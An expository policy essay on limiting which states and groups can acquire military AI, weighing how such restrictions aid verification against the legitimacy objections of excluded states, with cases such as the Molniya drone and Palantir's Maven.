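# Limiting Who Can Acquire Military AI: Verification Gains and Legitimacy Costs

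## Military AI and the ways to limit who has it

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces develop, buy or use. It includes target-recognition software in drones, planning tools, cyber tools and the chat models that officials use for office work. One way to govern it is to restrict which states and groups can get it. Supporters expect, among other things, that cheating will be easier to catch when fewer states and groups have the restricted capability. However, the states left out are subject to a restriction they never agreed to.

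AI has no settled definition. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) uses it as a catch-all term for computing techniques that solve problems only human cognition could solve before, such as interpreting a scene or handling language. Whether AI is military depends on who uses it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) counts any AI that national armed forces develop, operate or use. This includes many systems that are not weapons, as well as autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention once switched on.

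### Three systems in use

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, the drone carried a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars, inside such drones. They believe the system works in two stages. An operator programs a flight to a place such as the petrol station, and stored terrain images help the drone hold its course. Near the destination, software trained to recognise certain objects selects a target, such as propane tanks. The evidence is Ukrainian, and the newspaper did not show the wreck of the drone used in Zaporizhzhia, though its reporters photographed the modules in two others.

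The Maven Smart System, made by the American contractor Palantir, is a decision-support platform that combines data and intelligence from separate sources for commanders and speeds up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September. A Pentagon official credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day, during Epic Fury, the operation against Iran. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports a claim by Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which sells the system, that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Neither the number of strikes nor the planning time shows whether the targets were the right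 ones.

Maven included Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model that the public can also subscribe to. Anthropic wanted contract terms that barred certain uses of Claude tied to mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", talks collapsed, and in February 2026 the government labelled the company a supply chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Palantir's military work had moved to other models by September. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT better and found Grok faster. Sankar says the change had no operational impact. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, doubt that the Pentagon has found an adequate replacement, but the reports of difficulty they cite date from March.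 On either account, when one supplier tried to withhold certain uses, the customer turned to competitors within months.

### Use, development and possession

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, define arms control as agreements by which states control the research, development, production, fielding or employment of certain weapons. This definition covers several kinds of limit. A limit on use, such as the old attempts to keep bombers away from cities, doesn't restrict which weapons states have. A limit on development forbids making the weapon. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions forbid both making and stockpiling them, but leave the underlying technology open to all. A limit on possession determines who may have a weapon, or how many they may have. New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, capped numbers.

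Non-proliferation policy limits possession by keeping a technology from spreading to new holders, rather than limiting what existing holders do with it. In practice it also restricts development, since the usual way to stop a state from having something is to deny it the means of making it. Lamberth and Scharre therefore place the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at the stage of access to technology, before any weapon exists. Non-proliferation need not be arms control, which requires an agreement. For example, a government can forbid its own companies to sell chips abroad without any other state's consent.

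In the Molniya's case, a limit on use might require a person to confirm the target (long-running UN talks on autonomous weapons deal with rules of this sort). A limit on development would forbid both Russia and Ukraine to build software that picks targets on its own. A non-proliferation policy would try to stop anyone who lacks the Jetson modules and the trained software from getting them, but would not restrict a military that already has both.

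### What suppliers can withhold

Those who want to keep military AI from new holders can withhold finished weapons, chips, models, or the know-how and data used to make them. Withholding works much better for some of these than for others.

Finished weapons come from arms manufacturers, usually under government oversight. A drone can't be copied like a file, so a buyer who wants more than it was sold needs a factory and parts. The parts may be easy to get. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence counted 93 foreign-made electronic components in a new Russian drone. Refusing to sell a country complete drones does little if it can still get components like those. A cruise missile is clearly a military good, but cheaper weapons can be harder to classify because armies also fly off-the-shelf consumer drones. Inspecting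 a weapon from the outside also may not reveal whether it contains AI.

Chips have far fewer sources. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) found a chokepoint in the machines that make them, meaning a stage of production with so few suppliers that controlling them controls the supply. American firms dominated that equipment, so the US rules of October 2022 could cover chips bound for China even when a factory outside the United States made them. Chips appeal to anyone who wants to restrict AI in large part because copying one takes a fabrication plant. But chips are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, and nothing about a processor marks it as military. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that Nvidia does not sell the Jetson in Russia, but buyers there can get it through resale markets.

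The Jetson is a slightly unfair test, though, because an embargo's effect depends on how many chips a buyer needs. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, so smuggling in a few achieves little. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that even a leaky embargo can hold back large-scale training. Running a trained model takes much less computing power, and that is all a drone with one small module aboard has to do. The barrier to training also weakens over time. From 2012 to 2021, the computation needed to reach a given level on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months, falling to about one four-thousandth of what it was.

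Control over who can use an AI model depends mostly on where its file is kept. Private companies make the leading general models, and a company can keep a model on its own machines, let customers send it requests over the internet, and refuse any customer. This limit on who may use a system that its owner keeps is called access control. The company loses that control once someone else has the weights (the trained parameters that make up the model), because they can be copied exactly at almost no cost. Meta tried to limit who could have its LLaMA language model, but somebody leaked it on the message board 4chan. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sankar lists one, Nvidia's Nemotron, among the models the Pentagon now uses. Anyone who has a model's weights can also adapt it to a special purpose without repeating the expensive part of the training.

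Little also separates civilian models from military ones. In August 2026, tuned versions of Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's internal portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). One US official told Vincent that a privately paid Claude subscription at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the model to an inbox.

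Know-how and data are the hardest to restrict. Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, describe five steps in making a model: collecting large amounts of relevant data, balancing it, running a learning algorithm on it, testing the result, and correcting it with human feedback. Universities and ordinary companies have the skills to do this. Those skills are also becoming less necessary, because suppliers now sell or rent models that have been through most of these steps, and customers finish them using their own data.

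Russia's work on guidance shows how little of military AI passes through a point where a government could stop it. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russia's long-range autonomous weapons, follows a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology who in 2022 was discussing drone cameras and navigation without GPS. The same name later appeared on patents for recognising military vehicles automatically and for guiding aircraft. Molfar Intelligence Institute describes such guidance as cheap, free of critical components and easy to move between platforms. Part of the technology was already in use in the 1980s, when American Tomahawk missiles matched camera images to stored pictures of the terrain. Most of the data is also hard to restrict. A system that recognises propane tanks, for example, needs pictures of propane tanks,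 which no exporter could sensibly control. The exception is data that armed forces gather themselves and keep secret, which an outsider would have to steal or collect afresh.

The case for restricting possession is therefore stronger for some systems than for others. Lamberth and Scharre think a regime to "bottle up" AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed because the technology is too widespread, but they also think that control over large-scale computing could deny outsiders the most advanced capabilities. A system like Maven uses leading models and secure data centres, which the Pentagon itself finds scarce, and a supplier could withhold either, whereas the software in the Molniya requires very little that a supplier could withhold.

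### Why AI is harder to verify than missiles

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether an actor follows an agreed rule. The evidence may come from on-site inspectors or from a state's own satellites and spies. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests that weapons a state can develop in secret, especially nuclear and chemical ones, may need a formal inspection system, while national intelligence can be enough for others.

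Inspectors could verify limits on missiles by taking physical measurements. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked identical from outside. Nuclear warheads emit neutrons, and the two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, so experts built a detector that could tell them apart by their neutron readings with little disruption to the site. Fujimoto and Benz, who use this example, point out that the result was acceptable to both sides because it was a physical measurement that trained people could check independently against an objective standard.

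No comparable measurement shows what an AI model will do. An inspector with full access to the weights has only a very long list of numbers, and running the model on test cases shows only how it behaves in those cases. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing from its internals, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the field's methods do not yet produce conclusive evidence that its experts would all accept.

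Inspectors can still learn something about a military AI system. Ukrainian experts who examined the Molniya drone's code said it showed what kinds of targets the drone had been trained to attack. But they had the hardware, the code was not encrypted, and the software did a narrow job. A general model inside a planning system on a classified network would be much harder to inspect.

Lamberth and Scharre point out that if the permitted and banned versions of a system differ only in software, a state can install the banned one after inspectors leave, far faster than it could build a missile. Even a perfect inspection would therefore not ensure continued compliance. Devices that continuously monitor the software might detect the switch, but a routine update just before a conflict could look like a violation. Engineers could instead put the permitted code in hardware that nobody can rewrite. Either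 way, the inspected state has to let a rival examine its weapons closely, and the information that confirms compliance may also help the rival decide where to strike.

The older way around such problems is to regulate something visible instead of the thing that causes concern. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile because nobody could easily check which ones carried nuclear warheads. The equivalent for AI would be to ban all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI, or to track large stocks of chips. Tracking chips would serve both verification and non-proliferation, because an inspector who cannot tell what a model will do may still be able to tell whether a state has the computing power to train one.

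### Export controls and the states outside them

States routinely limit proliferation through export controls, government rules that forbid or license the transfer of goods, software or knowledge abroad. A supplier's refusal has little effect if another supplier agrees to provide the same thing, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. Exporting states therefore form supplier groups to coordinate their controls, usually without a treaty. One such group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, limits exports of certain classes of missile. Lamberth and Scharre count it among the informal arrangements that have had some success.

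A non-party state is one that has not joined the agreement or supplier group whose restrictions affect it. It has no formal obligation to the group, so it can build the restricted technology or buy it elsewhere without breaking a commitment. But its companies and armed forces still cannot buy what those of member states can, because of rules it had no part in writing. Whether it regards those rules as legitimate may affect how hard it works to get around them.

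Each such arrangement, from the 1968 nuclear treaty to the agreements now proposed for advanced AI, raises two questions. The first is whether the restriction makes evasion easier to detect. The second is how the arrangement treats those it excludes: whether they can join, what they get in exchange for going without, and who decides.

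## Whether fewer holders make cheating easier to catch

A holder is a state or group that has the restricted capability. The argument that fewer holders make cheating easier to catch needs four premises:

1. Restrictions keep some states and groups from getting the capability.
2. Some of those states and groups would have broken the rules if they had got it.
3. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have limited time and money, so with fewer suspects they can look harder at each one.
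4. Exclusion does not push anyone into violations that are harder to see.

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) think that for AI with military uses, non-proliferation is often easier to monitor than limits on what every state may develop. Tracking goods across borders is less invasive than tracking what a state does with them at home. When there are few suspects, violations are easier to detect and attribute, and spying on a few competitors is easier than spying on many. They also expect less temptation to cheat, because the tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first. But they call monitoring a "stumbling block" even for well-designed regimes, and think AI is probably harder to monitor than nuclear technology, except perhaps for chips.

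Restricting who can acquire military AI helps more with attributing a violation than with detecting one. If somebody uses a banned autonomous weapon and denies it, and only five states could have built it, investigators start with five suspects. But if somebody acquires the weapon in secret, every state outside the group of permitted holders is a suspect, and a tighter restriction makes that list longer.

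In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines how governments could check that nobody is doing forbidden research on the most advanced AI. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has in mind an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, so weapons are not the main subject. Three of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue are forms of non-proliferation: preventing the development of AI systems that could automate the forbidden research, preventing such systems from spreading, and keeping today's algorithms and training data secret. Scher concedes that prevention is not usually called verification, but includes it because a government can justifiably be more confident that a rival is not cheating if it knows the rival lacks the means.

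Restriction could also reduce how often inspectors must search for hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, making sure new chips go to those facilities, and finding chips that are already hidden. If the controls on new chips work, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. The paper considers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

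### An invented example

Suppose fifty states hold some military AI system and share 100 inspections a year, or two each. Each inspection has a 10% chance of finding an ongoing violation, and 4% of holders cheat, or two states on average. A cheating state has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of escaping detection in both inspections. The inspectors therefore detect 19% of cheating states and miss an average of 1.62.

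With only ten holders and the same total number of inspections, each holder gets ten inspections. The probability that a cheat escapes all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35, so the chance of detection rises to about 65%. If 4% of holders still cheat, there are 0.4 cheats on average, of which about 0.14 go undetected.

Most of this improvement comes from having fewer potential cheats. Limiting the holders to ten, while still inspecting each one twice, would cut the number of undetected cheats from 1.62 to 0.32. The extra inspections cut it further to 0.14. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the forty excluded states stop being a problem.

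Some of the forty excluded states may build the system covertly. If intelligence agencies have a 5% chance of detecting each one, since no inspector visits, each covert builder adds 0.95 unseen violations on average. The restriction removed 1.48 unseen violations, so the gain vanishes once 1.56 states, or about 3.9% of the forty, build covertly. That is slightly less than the 4% of holders who cheat in the example, so if excluded states build covertly as often as they would have cheated as holders, the restriction leaves slightly more violations unseen than before.

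The break-even point is not very sensitive to the 5% figure. It would rise to only 7.4% if intelligence agencies could find half of the covert builders. The number of excluded states that give up matters more.

In the example, each inspection is a new chance to detect a violation, but if a state keeps the banned system in a building that inspectors may not enter, the tenth inspection is no more likely to find it than the first. The example also leaves out deterrence, although a 65% chance of detection should deter some holders who would have risked a 19% chance. It counts all violations equally, however dangerous the violator, and leaves out timing. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that other states must discover a violation, and be able to disrupt it, before it significantly changes the balance of power.

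### The holders who remain

The example also gives every state the same chance of cheating, which is unlikely if the permitted holders are the strongest military powers. They have the most chips, researchers and practice at keeping secrets. If both expected cheats are among the ten states that keep the system, 0.70 cheats would go unseen even with 65% detection, and covert building by only 2.4% of the excluded states would cancel the gain.

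Inspectors also probably couldn't use the time they save. Emery-Xu and colleagues outline a non-proliferation model that leaves the technology with a few great powers and is meant to avoid intrusive verification of leading nations. They see this as an advantage because strong states are more likely to accept such a regime. They also note that international nuclear inspections apply largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not submitted to anything as invasive. If the ten remaining holders refuse inspections, the ten visits to each will not happen, and detection will depend on espionage.

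The case for excluding small armed groups is stronger. A terrorist organisation will not declare its software or admit inspectors, so keeping military AI from it may be the only available control. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it would probably be imperative to keep AI in fewer hands if it enabled large-scale destruction that could not be defended against, especially if small groups could cause it. This is a good argument for restriction, but it has little to do with inspecting the remaining holders more closely.

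Having few holders can also make rules easier to negotiate. Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control is more feasible when fewer countries have to agree, and that this helped during the Cold War, when agreement between the two superpowers was often enough. Two holders may agree on inspections that fifty never would, though both still have to want them.

A flat prohibition is easier to check than a rule with exceptions, which also favours restricting who can hold military AI. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a regime that tries to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses of computing power will have more trouble uncovering violations than one that forbids everything above a certain size. If an excluded state may not have a large computing cluster at all, finding one is enough to prove a violation, but when a permitted holder has one, inspectors still have to work out what it is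 used for.

### How long denial lasts

Denying a state the capability may only delay its acquisition. Scher expects that keeping algorithms and data secret would slow forbidden projects at first but would not provide "ongoing assurance" that those projects had made no progress. Algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge. Excluded researchers could also learn from openly published work, which Scher estimates is perhaps several months behind the leading companies. Company security is unlikely to stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model's weights.

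A delay still helps, since it gives other states more time to notice a project and respond. But a government that relies on the delay knows only that its rival started late. After a year without news, it cannot tell whether the rival has abandoned the project or caught up.

Violations may also come to require less computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that more actors can then break an agreement, so a restriction that excludes forty states today may exclude fewer in a few years. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other two enforcement tasks do.

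### Projects nobody knows about

A covert project is prohibited work whose existence is hidden from inspectors. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of verifying research restrictions, because most other mechanisms work only on organisations and chips that inspectors already know about.

Some AI research needs very little equipment. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements in pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, that developers had used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, Barnett estimated the total computation used to develop it and the capacity of the hardware. About half would still have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Scher, who relies on this finding, calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable"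 and knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

Satellites are of little help in finding eight chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect facilities drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, so even large sites would take some sorting. Monitoring the power grid could reveal a large data centre, though they note that a state might covertly generate substantial power with reactors like those on its warships. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest combining satellite and infrared images with site inspections and the records of companies that supply data centres. They expect inspectors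 to struggle with well-secured sites that are underwater or otherwise hidden.

Sales records also have gaps. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. A hundred thousand chips would make 12,500 clusters of eight.

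This does not mean that anyone with eight chips can secretly build a leading model. Scher cites practitioners who say that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones. A covert project therefore has to test its ideas on more hardware, which makes it easier to find. Barnett also found that, among innovations that used significant resources, their resource requirements doubled every year. A project with a small secret cluster might try to do its final training on a large monitored one. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code there for unfamiliar methods, which could expose the secret research.

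Covert projects also need staff, who may reveal them. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can contribute to the most advanced AI, few enough for intelligence agencies to watch many of them. Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects. But companies are working to automate their researchers' work. Once AI systems can do it without human experts, a covert project will need chips and a capable model but far fewer employees who might reveal it.

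Much military AI does not require frontier research. A state that copied the Russian Molniya drone, which carries one small computer, would be far below the scale at which satellites help detect violations. The premise that excluding states does not create hidden violators is therefore weakest for cheap battlefield software and strongest for systems that depend on very large models.

How easily cheating can be caught also depends on how states are excluded. A permitted holder can declare its systems openly, while an excluded state that wants the same systems has a reason to hide them. Some treaties, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, therefore require excluded states to accept inspections. A supplier group imposes no such duty on states outside it, so nobody has the right to inspect one that builds the restricted system in secret.

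### Why states refuse inspectors

A state may refuse inspection even when it does not intend to cheat. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain this with a model of two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. In the model, an agreement is possible only if monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much about the inspected state's other military secrets that the monitoring state would rather exploit them than keep the agreement.

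The condition for deterring a secret violation is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an attempt. S is what the two states together would lose if the agreement collapsed, and k is the cost of arming. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than under punishment. The factor δ, which is less than one, discounts future gains. The left side is the most that a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. The benefits of the agreement end if monitors catch the attempt or if it succeeds, because the model assumes that everyone can see a finished weapon.

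Restriction has a clearer role in the model than in the suspect-counting argument. Withholding parts and know-how lowers λ because a covert project then takes longer or fails more often, so a lower chance of detection is enough to deter it. But this doesn't help with a holder that already has both. A complete ban can also require closer monitoring than a partial one. Coe and Vaynman observe that this is true of holding a technically proficient state to zero nuclear weapons rather than a hundred, since a few hidden bombs change more when the state is supposed to have none.

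Raising τ usually means letting inspectors in, and they may learn where a base is vulnerable or how weak the army is. Two states cannot reach an agreement when deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman expect this more often when the weapon is small, quick to produce, similar to civilian goods or located close to other secrets, and when the state is generally closed.

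They find the problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections it allowed never reassured other governments. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which their spies could count, but failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces. Britain resisted the inspections such limits would have required because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses.

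The cases show that governments worried about exposure, but it is harder to show that this worry alone prevented agreement. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty from events such as leadership changes can make rivals willing to risk intensive verification. The model also assumes that monitors never raise false alarms, which is optimistic for software that changes with every routine update.

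### When military and civilian uses look alike

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why inspection is more dangerous for some technologies than for others. Almost everything armies use has some civilian counterpart, so dual use alone cannot determine whether arms control works, and they propose two properties that can. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much an inspector is likely to see beyond what the inspection is meant to check.

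| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles from the 1970s | Modest prospects, as with warships and aircraft; states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects, as with nuclear technology; states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them | Worst prospects, as with drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites |

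Limits on long-range missiles became easier to agree on once the missiles could be told apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but it wanted extensive inspections because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, military missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

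Vaynman and Volpe say a technology is in a "dead zone" when it has many uses and its military and civilian forms are hard to tell apart. They examined 24 weapon technologies, some of them in more than one period, and placed five cases in this zone: drones since 2006, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. The only agreement they found covering any of the five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major verification problems. Nuclear technology is also hard to distinguish, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But it has few uses and is usually kept separate from other activities, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the army.

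They expect military AI to fall into the dead zone, because the signs of its purpose lie inside the code and armed forces are building it into many other systems. This extrapolates from their data, which exclude components and enabling technologies, such as microprocessors, that are not themselves weapons or weapon platforms. The failure to control drones is closer evidence, but an inspector can at least count drones.

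### Inspecting AI without exposing everything else

The software in a drone or a planning system fits the dead zone well, but the large computing clusters that train leading models are a mixed case. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies both theories to an imagined US-China agreement to declare large training runs. A cluster of thousands of chips is a visible industrial site that needs power and cooling, but it may also serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor checking the size of a training run might ask about chip inventories, network traffic and the work itself. From the answers, the monitor could learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

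Better monitoring tools don't necessarily solve this. Daley points out that a rival could also use software that can detect a prohibited training run to infer other things from seemingly harmless records, including records it stores now and analyses years later. A state that fears this will hand over less, which leaves its rival less certain and more inclined to demand further access. Daley proposes designing monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and letting the inspected state check what the monitors collected and kept. Daley admits it is conjecture whether this would work against a determined government.

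A report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that weapons inspectors examine only "verification zones", the parts of a system that AI must not control, such as those that govern the use of force. Inspectors could also look for AI chips and check which parts of the system the chips control. These methods would expose less of the weapon, though the report says they need more research before anyone can judge whether they are practical. They would also suit a ban on certain functions better than a rule about who may have AI at all. AI anywhere in an excluded state's drone would break such a rule, so inspectors would have to search the whole drone.

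Governments decide partly on political grounds how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley recounts that neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspection. Governments negotiating over AI would face similar choices about how large a hidden project they could tolerate.

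Even with fewer holders, military AI would still look like civilian AI and still be tied up with its holders' other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states may do better to regulate behaviour than possession, since they can observe an action's effects without inspecting the system behind it. However, they can then respond only after the damage is done. Under such rules, a short list of holders would help investigators work out who was responsible, provided the list was complete. If an excluded state had secretly built the same system, investigators could blame a permitted holder for that state's attack.

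## What states outside a restriction can object to

An excluded state may build military AI in secret because it wants the system, but it may also think that the states denying it the system have no right to decide. Secret building by only a few excluded states can cancel the verification gain, so even a handful of governments that reject a restriction on principle could matter. It is hard to tell whether a government objects on principle or out of self-interest, because any government that wants a weapon has a reason to call the rule against it unfair, though its objections may still be sound.

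### Two senses of legitimacy

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing violations. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people widely believe it has that right. A group of exporting states could have good reasons for its restrictions and still provoke resentment, or it could receive respect it doesn't deserve.

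For Buchanan and Keohane, the right to rule requires both good rules and a reason to comply that doesn't depend on what people think of each rule. Club members have such a reason once they have agreed to follow the club's rules. A state that avoids autonomous weapons because it finds them useless isn't deferring to anyone, and it will probably change its mind if they become useful. Support based on moral reasons may last longer than support based on interest or fear, since interests change and threats lose credibility.

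Buchanan and Keohane have in mind institutions such as the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council. A supplier group differs in addressing its rules only to its members. But they also ask whether everyone within an institution's area of operation has reason not to interfere with it. A state outside a supplier group can interfere a good deal, for example by buying through resale markets or selling the restricted goods itself.

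### Consent, voice and fair shares

An excluded state can object that it never consented to the restriction, that it had no voice in the rules, or that it bears too much of the burden for too little of the benefit. These objections don't always go together, since a state may take part in the negotiations and still get a bad deal, or do well under a rule that others wrote.

Buchanan and Keohane give the complaint about consent limited weight, because a government that systematically violates its citizens' rights has no legitimacy to pass on to an institution, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. Even a weak democracy's consent may be hardly voluntary, since staying out of the WTO would do it serious harm. A small country that had to join a chip agreement or lose its supply of chips would be in the same position. They still hold a strong presumption that an institution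 is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. On this view, a complaint from Brazil counts for more than one from North Korea.

Buchanan and Keohane take the lack of a voice more seriously. They define accountability as requiring standards for those in charge, information about whether those standards are met, and someone able to penalize failures. Many institutions have all of this but answer to the wrong people. The World Bank, for instance, has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donors, which does little for the people its rules affect. A legitimate institution should also let outsiders challenge the terms of accountability, including whom it answers to. Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information critics would need.

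Supplier groups would find this standard hard to meet. Their members share intelligence about buyers, and publishing their reasons for refusing a sale could help smugglers. They could still publish their criteria, report how many licences they refuse, and hear complaints from the buyers they turn away.

The third complaint is about fairness, and here the standard is less definite. Buchanan and Keohane propose three substantive tests:

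- **Minimal moral acceptability:** the institution doesn't persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights.
- **Comparative benefit:** it provides benefits that states couldn't otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
- **Institutional integrity:** its conduct roughly matches its stated procedures and goals.

An institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more tests and meets them better. But respecting basic rights does not answer the complaint that rich countries dominate an institution and take more than their share. People disagree about what a fair share would be, which is one reason for institutions to provide for continuing argument about it.

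A supplier group for military AI would have most trouble meeting the standards of comparative benefit and integrity. The benefit depends on whether the restriction keeps dangerous systems from new holders, which is doubtful for cheap ones like the Molniya drone. Integrity depends on whether members apply the same rules to their allies. During the 1990s the IMF repeatedly relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons, and Buchanan and Keohane criticize it for this. A group that claimed to keep targeting software from abusive armies but sold it to abusive allies would have the same problem.

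### What the law allows

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party state without its consent. Under Article 35, such a state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend this and the state expressly accepts it in writing. Under Article 36, if the parties intend to give the state a right, it is presumed to agree unless it indicates otherwise. Ten states could therefore promise outsiders access to civilian AI without each one's signature, but they could not oblige an eleventh state to give up military AI without its written acceptance.

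A state outside a restriction does not need permission to arm. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the only rules that can limit a state's level of armaments are those the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise.

The same judgment shows how much freedom the supplier has. The United States had cut off aid to Nicaragua, reduced its sugar quota and finally imposed a full trade embargo. The court did not regard these measures as a breach of the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. A state need not continue trading with another unless it has promised to. The United States had made such a promise in a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce, and the court found that the embargo broke that treaty.

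WTO members generally may not restrict exports to each other through quotas or licences. However, the trade rules make an exception for measures a member considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, including measures on arms and on goods that supply a military establishment. In 2019, a WTO panel ruling on a dispute between Ukraine and Russia decided that panels may review a government's use of this exception. Lawyers could dispute whether the exception covers a chip that could go into either a hospital computer or a military planning system.

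A restriction can thus harm an excluded state without anyone breaking the law. The rule on third states covers obligations, and losing a chip seller does not impose a new obligation on the excluded state.

### From refusing a sale to using force

An excluded state has a stronger complaint the more a restriction interferes with it. A supplier interferes least when it only refuses to sell its own goods. It interferes more when it presses other suppliers to refuse or claims control over goods made abroad. It interferes most when it uses sabotage or force to try to stop the excluded state from developing the technology at home.

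A supplier doesn't need the buyer's consent to refuse a sale, just as a buyer doesn't need a seller's consent to shop elsewhere. Being the only possible supplier doesn't create a duty to sell either. Buchanan and Keohane use the term "duty dumping" for a similar mistake, which is to assume that an institution must provide something because it can and nobody else does. Excluded states have a better complaint about fairness, especially if the supplier promised access in exchange for restraint, as in the nuclear bargain, or if the refusal also deprives civilians. They also usually have no say in the decision, since the exporting government answers to its own voters. Buchanan and Keohane regard this as a general flaw of democracies, which have little reason to consider the interests of foreigners affected by their decisions.

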